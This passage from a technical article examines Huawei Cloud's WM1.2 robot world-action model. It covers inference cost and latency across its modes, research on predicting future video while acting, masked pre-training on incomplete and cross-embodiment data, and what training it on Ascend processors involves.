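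TMTPost mistakenly gives the unit as "TFLOPS", which normally means trillions of floating-point operations *per second* and measures a processor's speed. Huawei Cloud's figures are for the total number of operations in one run, which ranges from 3.99 trillion to 43.71 trillion. The highest figure is about 11 times the lowest.

Dividing the number of operations by the processor's speed gives a rough running time. A processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would need about 0.04 seconds for the mode with the fewest operations and 0.44 seconds for the one with the most. These estimates exclude time spent moving data to and from memory, and the speed is a round number for illustration, not a figure for an Ascend chip.

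The robot also needs each new chunk before the old one runs out. The launch reports don't give WM1.2's action horizon, the number of actions in a chunk, but Fast-WAM and several related models produce 32 at a time. At 20 commands a second, a chunk of that size lasts 1.6 seconds, so both modes would finish in time. On a processor that sustains only 20 trillion operations per second, the fastest mode would take 0.2 seconds and the slowest 2.2. In the slowest mode, the robot would stand still for about 0.6 seconds between chunks, even if it started computing the next chunk at the beginning of the current one.

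The mode also affects how quickly the arm can react. A cup sliding at 0.3 metres per second moves about 1.2 centimetres in 0.04 seconds and 13 centimetres in 0.44 seconds.

Real delays are usually longer than this estimate, because the processor also has to fetch the network's weights from memory. Five billion weights in BF16 take up 10 gigabytes, which takes 0.01 seconds to read at a terabyte per second. Ten runs of the network need ten readings, or 0.1 seconds in total. Image encoding, data transfer and inefficient software add more time.

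Measurements of Fast-WAM show how much these factors matter. Yuan and colleagues reported 190 milliseconds per chunk on an Nvidia RTX 5090D, while Zhou and colleagues measured 62 milliseconds on an RTX 5090 for a model of matching design. *Utility-WAM* (2026) reports about 275 to 279 milliseconds on an H100, measured from when the input data is in the computer's main memory to when the finished actions are there. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) reports 353 milliseconds on an H20. In that test, encoding the images, running the video network and running ten steps of the expert together took only about 70 milliseconds, although the separate timings don't add up exactly to the total delay. Huawei Cloud's operation counts are therefore useful for comparing the modes, but developers will have to measure the actual delay on their own hardware.

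We can't work out the model's size from the operation counts either, because they also depend on the number of tokens. As a rule of thumb, a transformer needs about two operations per weight for each token. A network with five billion weights and 400 tokens would need about 4 trillion operations for one run, and so would one with two billion weights and 1,000 tokens.

The factor of 11 does give a hint about the modes. Zhou and colleagues write the cost of a model that removes noise from video and actions together as

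*K* *C*_vid + *K* *C*_act

where *K* is the number of steps, *C*_vid is the cost of running the video network once and *C*_act is the cost of one step of the expert. If the model leaves out the future frames, it processes only the current frame, once, at a cost of *C*_cur, and the total falls to *C*_cur + *K* *C*_act. Ten runs of the large network in the expensive mode and one in the cheap mode would produce a gap of roughly the size that Huawei Cloud reports. Other combinations of steps and network sizes would too, so this remains a guess.

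### Does a robot gain from predicting while it acts?

A robot could use forecasts to compare possible movements, as TechNode's definition of a world model requires. Alternatively, its network could use information about the future internally while it forms a single chunk of actions. According to the launch reports, Joint mode produces one forecast and one set of actions. The reports don't mention WM1.2 comparing alternatives or having a component that could score possible movements, like the value expert in Dexmal's DW05 design.

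Results on using forecasts inside the network seem to conflict. In Fast-WAM, an early controlled test, Yuan and colleagues compared the model's standard version, which predicts video only during training, with a joint version and an inverse dynamics version. They started all three from Wan 2.2 and kept the training as similar as they could.

On RoboTwin 2.0, the standard version succeeded 91.8% of the time, the joint version 90.6% and the inverse dynamics version 91.3%. On LIBERO, the joint version did best at 98.5%, followed by the inverse dynamics version at 98.0% and the standard version at 97.6%. Generating video also made the robot much slower. The inverse dynamics version took 810 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 190 for the standard version. In the towel-folding test on a real robot, the inverse dynamics version succeeded most often, but the standard version worked faster. Yuan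 and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from predicting video during training.

The two versions differ far more on some RoboTwin tasks than they do on average. In standard scenes, the version without prediction opened a microwave in 62% of attempts, compared with 3% for the joint version. The version without prediction also led by wide margins in pressing a stapler and placing a can in a basket. Across the other 47 tasks, the joint version was ahead by about 1.2 percentage points in the published scores. Leaving out a model's three best tasks will always make it look worse, so this doesn't reverse the overall result, but it does show that the small lead of the version without prediction depends on a few tasks. It also shows that prediction at run time can help with some movements and badly disrupt others.

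A greater limitation is that Fast-WAM's tests closely resembled its training. The 27,500 RoboTwin training demonstrations covered the same 50 tasks as the test, and 25,000 of them used randomised scenes like those in the test's harder half. A robot trained on thousands of similar cases may have less need to predict what will happen next.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by using Fast-WAM's design and training settings and changing only whether the action tokens could use the future frames. They then measured the success rate under less familiar conditions:

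| Test | Actions use future frames | Actions don't use future frames |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, objects' positions and other conditions | 67.72% | 53.75% |
| 10 demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 96.95% | 88.50% |
| New tasks, with no training data for them | 6.25% | 2.10% |
| New tasks, with training videos but no recorded actions | 69.90% | 5.90% |

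The first row agrees with Yuan and colleagues, and the others show what their tests missed. The 14-point gap under changed conditions is the most relevant to ordinary use, because cameras move and lighting changes in any workplace. The 64-point gap in the last row is less surprising than it looks, because the videos of the new tasks trained only the video branch. A design that keeps the actions from using that branch's predictions has little chance to benefit from those videos.

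Zhou and colleagues found that the robot did not need fully generated video. They took a model whose actions could use the future frames and stopped the video network after one of its ten steps. The future frames were still pure noise, but the robot performed about as well as it did with finished video. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the remaining nine steps added at most 1.8 points, and they slightly lowered success under changed conditions.

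The way the video network is trained helps explain this result. To remove noise, the network must begin predicting what will happen next in its very first step, so the action tokens can use those calculations before any picture exists. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the noise with zeros, success on new tasks with training videos fell from 97.2% to 9.8%. Learned placeholder values did about as badly. Neither kind of input appeared in the video network's original training, so the change probably disrupted the useful calculations.

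Zhou and colleagues used this finding to build Simple-WAM, which runs the video network once with noise in place of the future frames, and they devoted more of its training to that case. It succeeded 79.5% of the time under changed conditions. It took 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for the version that generated full video and 62 for the version without future frames. On a real two-armed robot, Simple-WAM succeeded 69.2% of the time when lighting, layout and background changed, compared with 25.2% for the version without future frames. Each real-world task had only 30 trials, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

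Kapoor and colleagues independently found the same pattern, with Fast-WAM matching a model that generates the future only on familiar tasks.

Other experiments support using less computation for prediction, at least on familiar tasks. *Efficient-WAM* (2026) reports that reducing the video steps from ten to two cut the delay from about 430 to 139 milliseconds on RoboTwin's standard scenes and lowered success by only 0.8 points. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) presents a model that predicts a compact description of the future instead of video. Adding this prediction to π0.5 increased the delay by about 70 milliseconds and raised LIBERO success from 96.9% to 97.4%, but a gain that small could be due to chance if the test used the usual 2,000 attempts.

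*Utility-WAM* shows that more prediction can also make a robot perform worse. It compared the same model with video generation on and off. Always generating video raised the score by 0.8 points on LIBERO but lowered it by 0.8 on RoboTwin, and it increased the delay by 70% and 89% respectively. A version that adjusted the amount of video scored 1.5 points higher than the model with no video on LIBERO and 1.4 points higher on RoboTwin. It averaged 8.7 video steps per decision on LIBERO and 2.5 on RoboTwin, which increased the delay by 59% and 17%.

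The evidence therefore favours letting the actions use some information about the future, especially when a robot will meet unfamiliar conditions, but gives little reason to generate a finished video each time. Zhou and colleagues tested only a five-billion-weight video network without large-scale pre-training on robot data, and they leave open whether their result holds with such training. In their comparison, the VLA π0.5, which has that training but doesn't predict future video, scored 84.4% under changed conditions, higher than Simple-WAM. Huawei Cloud also pre-trained WM1.2 on robot data, so it may gain less from prediction at run time than these experiments suggest.

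Action-only mode could remove the future frames altogether, as Fast-WAM does, or keep them as noise and run the backbone once, as Simple-WAM does. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, these two approaches differed by only 13 milliseconds but by almost 26 points of success under changed conditions. The launch reports describe the mode's output but not its internal steps, so a buyer can't tell from them which approach it resembles.

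Huawei Cloud doesn't appear to have published separate success rates for the four modes. ifeng Tech reports the company's two benchmark averages without naming the mode that produced them, and according to Le Fil Robotique's summary, the documentation of 30 November added no new leaderboard scores. If the averages came from the mode that uses the most computation, a factory running the one that uses the least would get its lower delay but might not get the advertised success rate.

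## Training on incomplete data and on different robot bodies

In pre-training, both π0.5 and WM1.2 learned from recordings of robots at work. These recordings are expensive. Somebody has to steer a real robot through a task, put the objects back and start again, so an hour of recordings takes more than an hour of work. TMTPost's contributor puts the cost at 500 to 2,000 yuan per hour, without naming a source.

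Open collections are therefore fairly small. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a university project that compares ways of building WAMs, lists 1,285 hours for DROID, which covers one type of robot arm, and 2,306 hours for AgiBotWorld-Beta. Some companies record training data without a robot. TechNode reported that Xiaomi pre-trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on more than 100,000 hours of UMI data, which people produce by doing tasks with a handheld gripper.

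The recordings also differ in what they contain. DROID has two cameras facing the robot's surroundings and one on its wrist, while AgiBot has one on the head and one on each hand, according to *ZimaBlue* (2026), which describes a WAM from the Joy Future Academy. First-person video of people usually has a single view and no robot commands. DROID has 10 frames a second and RoboCOIN, another collection, has 30, so 30 frames cover three seconds in DROID but only one in RoboCOIN.

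Training only on complete recordings would mean discarding much of the data. For example, if action labels, depth and a full set of camera views were each missing from half of the clips, independently of one another, only one clip in eight would have all three.

### Training on what each clip contains

Huawei Cloud trains the model on each sample using only the signals that sample contains. ChinaTechNews translates the method's name as "multi-granularity supervised data adaptive pre-training framework". According to ifeng Tech, the framework accepts data with missing action labels, some invalid action values, missing depth or incomplete camera views. "Multi-granularity" probably refers to the different sizes of these gaps, from a whole signal down to a single number. Wu said the model should be able to eat both coarse chaff and fine grain, Zhidongxi reported.

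The usual tool for this is a **validity mask**, a list of ones and zeros that marks which values exist. The attention mask described earlier controls which tokens can use each other, while a validity mask controls which errors count in training. The launch reports give no formula, so the following is an illustration of the general method and not Huawei Cloud's own loss:

L = Σₖ λₖ × (Σⱼ *m*ₖⱼ *e*ₖⱼ) / (Σⱼ *m*ₖⱼ)

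Here *k* runs over the signals, such as colour video, depth and actions, and *j* runs over the values within a signal. The squared error of one value is *e*ₖⱼ. The mask *m*ₖⱼ is 1 if the recording contains that value and 0 if it doesn't, and λₖ is the signal's weight. When a signal is missing entirely, the software skips its term.

A phone video of a person putting a cup on a shelf has no depth or action data, so training omits those loss terms and uses the clip only for predicting the scene. A robot recording whose depth sensor failed can still be used to train colour video and action prediction. WM1.2's two ways of producing a movement share one action target, so a clip without action labels would presumably train neither.

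The software needs some number in each gap, usually zero, and without a mask the network would learn to reproduce those zeros. Training on thousands of human videos with zeros in place of actions would then teach a robot to stay still when it sees, for example, a cup.

Developers also have to decide what to divide the error by. WM1.2 has 96 action values for robots. A robot with two six-joint arms, each with a gripper, fills 14 of them, and the other 82 mean nothing for it. If the network is off by 0.1 on each of the 14, each squared error is 0.01 and the total is 0.14. The average depends on the divisor:

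- Over the 14 valid values: 0.14 / 14 = 0.01
- Over all 96 values: 0.14 / 96 ≈ 0.0015

The movements are equally wrong in both cases, but the second average is about seven times smaller. The video terms don't shrink with it, so training would mostly reduce errors in the predicted scene and improve the actions more slowly. Developers could multiply the action term by seven, but that factor would suit only this robot. An arm with seven joints and a gripper fills eight values, so it would need a factor of 12. Dividing by the number of valid values corrects the average for both robots.

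One argument against averaging over valid values is that every robot's sample counts equally, so each joint of a two-arm robot counts for less than each joint of a single arm. Wang and colleagues publish a loss that sums the masked errors without dividing by the number of valid values. This gives each joint equal weight, so robots with more joints have more influence on the network.

Adding or averaging errors makes sense only if the values are on comparable scales. For a gripper position in metres, an error of 0.1 is 10 centimetres, and the gripper would miss a cup. For a joint angle in radians, the same error is about 6 degrees, and the gripper might still reach the cup. ZimaBlue therefore rescales changes in position to run from −1 to 1, based on the usual range in the data.

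When camera views are missing, training needs a mask on the input as well as on the loss. In *ZimaBlue*, the image canvas has three rows, one for each possible camera. A human video fills one row, and padding fills the other two. The mask removes the padding from both the attention step and the loss, so the network doesn't learn to predict blank images or use them as clues. Without the input mask, it could learn that two blank rows mean "a person, not a robot", which would mislead it when a robot's camera fails. The launch reports don't specify whether WM1.2's masks also cover its inputs.

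A mask handles missing values but not wrong ones. A false depth reading from a glass still counts as valid unless another check catches it. Wang and colleagues cleaned their data separately for this reason. They discarded a recording if, for example, the robot's measured movement didn't follow its commands or the video was out of step with the other signals in more than 2% of frames. Cleaning and sampling together cut the data from about 14,300 hours to about 6,400. A model that accepts incomplete data needs such checks at least as much as one that doesn't, because incomplete sources probably contain more errors too.

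### One model for many bodies

Even a complete recording can mislead a network if its numbers mean different things on different robots. The simplest way to keep each robot's numbers separate is to join the action vectors end to end, so that one robot might use positions 1 to 8 and the next positions 9 to 22. No two robots then share a position, but the vector grows with every robot added, and its layout doesn't show that one arm's elbow is related to another's.

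Padding keeps the vector short by starting every robot's values at position 1 and filling the unused end with zeros. Its weakness is that the same position can hold different quantities on different robots. Position 7 is the last joint of a seven-joint arm but the gripper of a six-joint arm, so the same output has to produce an angle for one robot and a width for the other.

Wu rejected simply joining the dimensions end to end because, he said, this loses the differences between individual bodies. TMTPost's contributor writes that directly joining data from different bodies can cut the success rate from 98% to 18%. The article gives no source, robot or task for these figures, so they are weak evidence.

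A better method gives each value in the action vector a fixed physical meaning. ZimaBlue's vector has 100 values, with separate places for the left gripper's position, the right arm's joints, the fingers, the wheels and other parts. A DROID arm fills 17 of them: nine for the gripper's position and rotation, one for its opening and seven for the joints. The mask removes the other 83. OpenWAM's vector has 80 values, with 34 for each arm and hand and 12 reserved for parts such as a mobile base.

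Huawei Cloud uses 96 values for robots and a separate 168 for human movement, and each keeps its own physical meaning. The launch reports don't list what the values represent. A digital skeleton of 55 joints with three rotation values each, plus three values for the body's position, would have 168, but other layouts could also total 168.

The separate human set is the most distinctive part of the design. In OpenWAM and ZimaBlue, human video has no valid action values, so it trains only scene prediction. Huawei Cloud's team trains on human and robot movements together, according to Wu, so a clip with tracked body motion can also teach the model about movement. Wu describes a shared "language" of movement, which Zhidongxi compares to a translator, but the reports mention no step that converts human gestures into robot commands.

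The model also needs to know which body it controls. According to TMTPost's contributor, WM1.2 does this through **embodiment conditioning**, meaning that the network receives information about the body as an input. With *b* for the body, the policy becomes

p(*a* | *o*, *l*, *b*)

The camera images often show which robot is in use, but a wrist camera may show only the gripper, and two arms with different joints can have the same gripper. Without *b*, the network could produce a mixture of commands that suits neither arm.

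Developers can supply *b* as a learned list of numbers for each robot, as a description of the robot's joints, or through separate input and output layers for each robot. The choice matters most for a new robot, because a learned list requires some training data from that robot, while a description could in principle work immediately. The launch reports don't identify which method Huawei Cloud chose.

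### A wheeled robot learns from human hands

A wheeled robot with one arm is a hard test for any such design. Suppose the arm has seven joints and a gripper, and the base takes a forward speed and a turning speed, so the robot fills 10 of the 96 values. Its training data includes an example of a person holding a jar in the left hand and unscrewing the lid with the right.

A network that predicts the scene can learn from the video that the lid has to turn before it lifts and that the hand approaches it from above, and both are useful to the robot. But the robot has no second arm to hold the jar, so if it copied the right hand it would spin the whole jar. It has to wedge the jar against something first, and perhaps nobody in the data ever needed to do that. Using *b* to indicate "one arm" helps only if the training data also includes examples of one-armed robots dealing with this kind of problem.

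Wheels add another difficulty because the robot can match a person's 10-centimetre forward reach either by extending its arm or by driving forward 10 centimetres with its arm still. Both movements put the gripper in the same place, but the first changes only the joint values and the second only the wheel speed. Human video can't show which is better for the robot, since the floor may be slippery or a shelf may block the base. It also contains no wheel commands, so only recordings of wheeled robots can train the two wheel outputs directly.

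Measuring movements from the gripper's own starting position removes some of the differences. *ZimaBlue* gives the formula

Δ*p* = *R*₀⁻¹ (*p* − *p*₀)

where *p*₀ and *R*₀ are the gripper's position and orientation at the start of the chunk and *p* is the target position. Two grippers that each move 10 centimetres in the direction they point get the same Δ*p*, even if one belongs to a tall robot and the other to a short one. This makes reaches comparable, but it doesn't supply a missing arm or decide when to drive.

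Human video therefore probably helps this robot mostly by showing how objects behave, while the robot learns the commands from its own recordings. Zhidongxi says WM1.2 is designed for various robot bodies, including single-arm, two-arm and wheeled ones, but reports no results for transferring a skill between them.

### Does human video help robots?

Video without action labels can help only if the action tokens can access the video branch. On RoboTwin 2.0, Wang and colleagues' model succeeded 92.4% of the time when action tokens could use video tokens, and 87.4% when neither group could use the other.

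They then compared types of data in the 600-hour experiment that produced *pretrain_robot_only*. The experiment's robot recordings came from RoboCOIN. Two other models used 350 hours of first-person human video from the EgoDex collection and 250 hours of robot recordings. One learned from both types at once. The other learned from the human video first and then from the robot recordings, and OpenWAM's *pretrain_two_stage_robot* is its checkpoint after the robot stage. A fourth model skipped this pre-training. All four had the same design and the same further training on RoboTwin's clean scenes. The researchers tested them on clean scenes and on randomised ones, which were not part of that further training.

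In clean scenes, pre-training helped only a little, and the model with robot data alone did best. In randomised scenes it helped much more, and both models with human video beat the one without. The order of the data made almost no difference.

This is good evidence for mixing human video with robot data, because the models trained with human video did better on unfamiliar scenes with less than half as much robot data. At the prices quoted by TMTPost's contributor, the 350 hours of robot recordings left out of their training would cost 175,000 to 700,000 yuan. But the experiment tested only one ratio on one simulated two-arm benchmark, so it doesn't show how much robot data a developer can safely replace, or whether a robot with a very different body would benefit.

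Another study found an even larger advantage for human video. According to its abstract on OpenTrain, a research aggregator, models with human pre-training had success rates on real robots that were 52.5% higher on familiar tasks and 90% higher on unfamiliar ones than models with the same amount of robot pre-training. Both studies favour human video for unfamiliar conditions, but in OpenWAM robot data did better in familiar ones. Differences in data quality or in the tests could explain this, and neither result may hold for a developer's own robot.

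*ZimaBlue* asks what happens when the total amount of data grows. Its developers first trained the model to predict video, then added actions from four families of robots, and finally specialised it for the robot they wanted to use. They tested several versions on real-robot tasks that were absent from the training data:

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| About 300 hours from the target robot | 36.1% |
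| With recordings of several robots, about 6,000 hours | 46.1% |
| With 60,000 hours of video as well | 66.9% |
| With more than 120,000 hours of video | 77.8% |

The overall gain of almost 42 points is unlikely to be due to chance in any reasonably sized test, but the individual gains are less certain. With 100 trials per version, for instance, the standard error of the difference between the first two rates would be about 7 points, so a gain of 10 could easily be luck. Doubling the video from 60,000 to 120,000 hours added 10.9 points, about half as much as the first 60,000 hours, so returns may be falling.

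The table doesn't isolate the effect of human video either, because the video collection also included simulated and real robots. Some of it came from DROID, the set-up the developers used for the real-robot tests. More data can also mean more training, which might account for part of the gain. Still, the result supports the idea behind Huawei Cloud's masks, since the first stage used no action labels. Robot recordings totaling 120,000 hours would cost 60 to 240 million yuan at 500 to 2,000 yuan an hour.

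Labelled data is still valuable when developers can get it. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks, ZimaBlue beat every other model in its comparison except Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the VLA with more than 100,000 hours of UMI data. The two models differ in too many ways for this result to show which type of data is better.

A shared action vector doesn't guarantee that data from one body will help another. Wang and colleagues used their findings to train a larger model, OpenWAM-α, on about 6,400 hours of data, with human video making up 30% of the samples. It ranked first in a test on real two-armed robots. But on LIBERO-Plus, which tests a single simulated arm under changed conditions, it succeeded 69.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% for π0.5. Its success rate was 33.8% when the camera position changed.

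Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the training data, which contained few single-arm recordings and little variety in their camera positions. They also suspect that predicting detailed images makes a model sensitive to changes in the view. Both explanations come from comparing finished models that differ in many other ways, so neither is certain. If the first is right, the thousands of hours of two-arm and human data did not make up for the shortage of single-arm data, even though all the robots used a shared vector with the same meanings.

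### What Huawei Cloud disclosed

These results make the composition of WM1.2's training data important, but Huawei Cloud has disclosed little about it. The launch reports don't give the number of hours, the names of the datasets or the share of the data that shows human movement. ifeng Tech and Zhidongxi both mention storage for petabytes of multimodal data, which is the capacity of the company's system, not the amount it used to train the model.

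Huawei Cloud also doesn't appear to have published an **ablation**, a test that removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged, for either technique. Without one, a high average score for the finished model doesn't show what either technique contributed. To test the masks, Huawei Cloud would have to train one model only on complete samples and another on all samples, using the same amount of computation. To test the cross-body design, it could train a model without human movement data or without information about the body, then compare the results on each type of robot.

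Users may find answers to some of the design questions in the files from 30 November. According to Le Fil Robotique's summary, the files include code for post-training, and anyone who adapts the model to a new robot needs to know where that robot's joints belong among the 96 values. If the software lets users set the robot body, they can give the model the wrong one and see whether its success rate falls. The effect of the masks is harder to test from outside because it is already in the weights, and measuring it would mean repeating the pre-training.

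## What it means for the model to be built for Ascend

Repeating WM1.2's pre-training would take a large cluster of processors. Huawei Cloud used its parent company's Ascend 910C, according to Le Fil Robotique's summary of the release documentation. This is more specific than the launch slogan "Ascend-native" or TechNode's phrase "built for its Ascend computing platform", which could each mean any of four things:

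- The finished model runs on Ascend.
- Huawei Cloud did the post-training on Ascend.
- It did the pre-training there too.
- Its engineers designed the architecture and the low-level code around the hardware.

Engineers can train a model entirely on Nvidia processors and adapt it to Ascend afterwards, so a model can be "native" in the first sense but not the others.

The evidence for the first sense is good. The release includes a Docker image, a package of the software a program needs, for Linux computers with ARM64 chips and Ascend processors. The evidence for pre-training is less direct, because it is a second-hand report of Huawei Cloud's own statement. The claim is still plausible. Huawei Cloud has easier access to Ascend chips than almost anyone, and the STAR Market Daily's launch report is consistent with the claim, though it doesn't separate pre-training from post-training. If Huawei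 Cloud did the pre-training on Ascend, it had little reason to move the much smaller job of post-training elsewhere.

The fourth sense has the weakest support. TMTPost's contributor reads the slogan this way but gives no example. The techniques Zhidongxi lists for the platform are also common on Nvidia hardware, as are networks that resemble DualAct, such as Fast-WAM. Better evidence would be a layer size chosen to suit Ascend's arithmetic units, or the training speed before and after such a change. Outsiders can't check the training framework for such evidence because Huawei Cloud shares that code only with selected partners.

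### Did the backbone start from another model?

"Pre-trained on Ascend" can also describe a model that got most of its training elsewhere. Many WAMs begin as open video generators. *AHA-WAM and Fast-WAM RoboCOIN Pretrained Checkpoints*, for example, describes two models that use components of Alibaba's Wan2.2. Their developers trained them for 45,000 steps on robot recordings and called this stage pre-training, although Alibaba had already done the original video training.

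If Huawei Cloud did the same, its statement about the 910C would be accurate but cover only the later part of training. "Trained on Chinese computing" would then mean that Ascend can adapt a large video model to robots, a smaller achievement than producing one from random weights. Starting from scratch is also possible, as Robbyant did with LingBot-VA 2.0, partly because a network can lose earlier abilities when developers convert it to a new design.

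The press accounts leave open whether WM1.2 was trained from scratch, but anyone with the checkpoints can investigate. They can first check whether the model has the same number of layers as an open video model and uses as many numbers per token. If it does, they can compare the weights, since further training usually leaves a network measurably closer to its starting point than to an unrelated network of the same shape. For now, the evidence supports the claim that WM1.2 was pre-trained on Ascend, but is not enough to show that it was trained from scratch there.

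### The processors and their software

The 910C is a data-centre processor that combines two chips in one package. Like other NPUs, it is designed mainly to multiply large matrices, which is most of the computation in a transformer. Training a video model takes many such processors, which must constantly exchange data. A **supernode** connects them with faster links than an ordinary data-centre network, so they work more like one large machine.

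Huawei has built supernodes at several sizes. *MindSpeed RL* (2025), which presents training software for Ascend, reports experiments on a supernode of 384 NPUs. In September 2025 Huawei announced the Atlas 950 and Atlas 960, which hold 8,192 and 15,488 Ascend cards, according to Huanqiu's *华为云CloudRobo打破本体限制,驱动机器人在“云端无限进化”* (2025). Zhidongxi lists supernodes among the platform's features, but the accounts of WM1.2 don't say how many 910Cs were used or how long training took, so outsiders can't estimate what the model cost.

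CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) is the software layer between Ascend processors and a developer's program. Most developers write models in PyTorch, an open-source library. When a PyTorch program multiplies two matrices on an Nvidia processor, the library calls a CUDA routine. On Ascend, an add-on called torch_npu passes the same request to CANN, which runs a routine written for Ascend processors, so much of the model's code can stay the same on both.

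The difficulties come from mismatched software and from code that calls an Nvidia routine directly, as fast implementations of attention often do. The *NPU (Ascend) Quick Start Guide* for Twinkle, another training toolkit, says that PyTorch and torch_npu must have exactly the same version number. RLinf's *RL with LIBERO on Ascend CANN* shows that little else may need to change. The user installs the Ascend add-on and sets the simulator to render images on the CPU, while the tasks, learning algorithms and settings stay the same. Rendering on the CPU is usually slower, and a robot simulator has to render every camera image.

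Huawei's own training software for Ascend uses some Nvidia code. *Wan2.2模型微调实践* (cxiaolong, 2025) explains how to train Alibaba's video generator with Huawei's MindSpeed-MM library. The steps include copying in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source training code, and one setting in the script has no effect on the NPU and is there only to pass a check in that code. It is unknown whether Huawei Cloud used MindSpeed-MM for WM1.2, but the example shows that "native" software can still depend on Nvidia's.

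### Fitting long video into memory

cxiaolong's guide also offers a convenient example of why video is hard to train on. Its sample clips have 81 frames of 480 by 832 pixels. Wan2.2 compresses each clip to 21 latent frames and divides each of those into 1,560 tokens, for a total of 32,760. In the attention step every token can use every other, which makes about 1.07 billion pairs. A clip twice as long has about four times as many pairs, so the computation grows much faster than the video.

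Good attention software avoids storing all the pairs at once, but training still needs a lot of memory. The processor has to hold the weights, the corrections to them and the optimiser's running averages, at roughly 16 bytes per weight. It also has to keep **activations**, the intermediate results of each layer, because training works backwards from the error to find out how each weight contributed to it. A rough estimate of the memory per processor is

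*M* = 16 *N* / *S* + 2 *r* *T* *D* *L* / *C*

*N* is the number of weights, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the number of values per token and *L* the number of layers. The factor of 2 is the number of bytes per value in BF16. Engineers can change the other three variables. *S* is the number of processors that share the weights, *r* is the number of arrays stored per layer, and *C* is the number of processors that share one clip.

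The network in the guide has 14 billion weights, 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per token. On a single processor that stores ten arrays per layer, the first term is 224 gigabytes and the second is about 134 gigabytes. The total, about 358 gigabytes, is more than one Ascend processor can hold.

**Parameter sharding** raises *S*. Each processor permanently stores only a share of the weights and fetches the rest of each layer just before using it. With eight processors, the first term falls from 224 to 28 gigabytes.

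**Activation recomputation** lowers *r*. The processor keeps only the input to each layer, discards the other results and recalculates them when needed. With *r* at 1, the second term falls to about 13 gigabytes, plus 3 for the layer being recalculated. This requires an additional forward run, which raises the total computation by roughly a third, since the backward run takes about twice as long as the forward one.

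**Context parallelism** raises *C* by dividing one clip's tokens among several processors. Most of a layer treats each token separately, so the processors can work independently until the attention step, where the tokens have to exchange information. Ulysses, the method selected in the guide, has the processors swap data at that step so that each one has all the tokens but only some of the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. Four processors would take ten of the 40 heads each and swap the results back afterwards.

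Sharding and recomputation reduce the memory needed in the example to about 45 gigabytes per processor. The guide recommends at least eight processors, turns sharding on and leaves context parallelism at 1, so each processor handles its own clip. A robot model may need more memory, since three camera views of the same length would triple the tokens and raise the stored activations to about 40 gigabytes even with recomputation. Dividing each clip among four processors would reduce that to about 10 gigabytes per processor.

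These figures are for Wan2.2, not WM1.2, but they show why Zhidongxi's report mentions the three techniques together with supernodes. Sharding moves weights between processors at every layer, and context parallelism moves tokens between them, so slow links would leave processors idle.

### The speed-up of 2.78 times

The launch also included a figure for **reinforcement learning**, training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for success. According to Zhou Jiaqi's *RLinf v0.3正式发布，一站式具身智能开发平台来了* (2026), the Chinese company Infinigence AI developed RLinf, an open-source framework for this training, with Tsinghua University and others. Zhidongxi reports that version 0.4 greatly improves support for Ascend and raises throughput, the amount of work completed per second, by up to 2.78 times. Wu said that his team had worked with Yu Chao's group at Tsinghua to bring RLinf to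 the platform, and that inference efficiency and training throughput had risen two to three times.

Neither statement includes a baseline or a workload. The most likely baseline is RLinf's earlier software on the same chips. RLinf's *Release Notes* list support for running the whole process on Ascend as new in version 0.3, from July 2026, and a first working port usually has a lot of room for optimization. A speedup over earlier software doesn't show how Ascend compares with Nvidia. If the old version completed 100 simulated attempts a minute and the new one completes 278, similarly priced Nvidia processors might complete 200 or 500.

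The speedup depends on the workload because reinforcement learning alternates between simulating the robot, running the model and updating its weights. If these steps run one after another, a speedup of 2.78 times is possible only if the parts the engineers did not speed up took at most 36% of the original time (1 ÷ 2.78). A task that spends most of its time rendering camera images could not gain that much from faster NPU code alone. "Up to" suggests that 2.78 times was the best of several results.

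*MindSpeed RL* gives more detail, reporting gains of 1.42 to 3.97 times over existing systems and naming the four language models and the 384-NPU supernode used to measure them. Large gains from software are not unusual on other hardware either. RLinf's notes for version 0.3 report that techniques including Nvidia's CUDA Graph feature raised throughput almost fourfold for fine-tuning DreamZero, a policy built on a video generator.

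The 2.78 figure describes the cloud platform. The launch reports don't connect it to WM1.2's training, so it is not evidence that the model was faster or cheaper to train.

### Earlier world models on Ascend

TMTPost's contributor presents WM1.2 as a first for Chinese computing, but words the claim in two ways. The article first claims that only Nvidia's CUDA and Google's TPU systems had run the complete training process of the world's top world models. It later claims that no Chinese computing stack could yet fully run any world model.

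Huawei's own code collections contradict the second wording, at least in its ordinary meaning. By June 2026 they held examples for several models that their developers or users call world models:

| Model | Training on Ascend | Running on Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2, 2 and 14 billion weights | Yes | Yes |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5, 2 billion weights | Not covered | Yes |
| AgiBot-based world model, 1.3 billion weights | Yes, with existing weights | Yes |
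| Wan2.2, 14 billion weights | Fine-tuning of existing weights | Yes |

The Cosmos models are Nvidia's. Ascend's *Cosmos-Predict2 for PyTorch* lists training and inference as supported, but checked only by the developers who did the port, without the further testing Ascend requires for a full release.

CANN's *Cosmos-predict2.5-2B视频生成具身智能世界模型昇腾使用指南* shows what such a port involves. The user downloads Nvidia's code, replaces some of the files and runs a script that adapts the rest to the NPU. The user then checks the result by comparing the video with one from an Nvidia machine and confirming that five quality scores fall within set ranges. The model produces clips of about 5.8 seconds, and the example, a robot arm pouring a drink, took about 920 seconds to generate. This set-up could therefore supply training videos but would be too slow to control a robot.

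The AgiBot example in the CANN collection comes closest to a world model in the strict sense. It trains on recordings from AgiBot's robots and uses code from EnerVerse-AC, which predicts video from a robot's actions. It also requires the weights of Wan2.1-Fun-Control, a video model. Wan2.2 takes text as input, not actions, so it is a world model only under the broad definition. The training script in cxiaolong's guide has "pretrain" in its name, but it loads weights that Alibaba had already trained.

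Musa, the platform of the chip designer Moore Threads, was another Chinese option besides Ascend. RLinf's notes for version 0.3 list support for reinforcement learning with a Wan world model on Musa.

If "fully" means the whole process, from random weights to a working robot, these examples don't refute the contributor's claim, because none of them goes that far. They also don't refute the earlier wording about top models. But WM1.2 would have to meet the same whole-process standard, and it too may have started from somebody else's video model.

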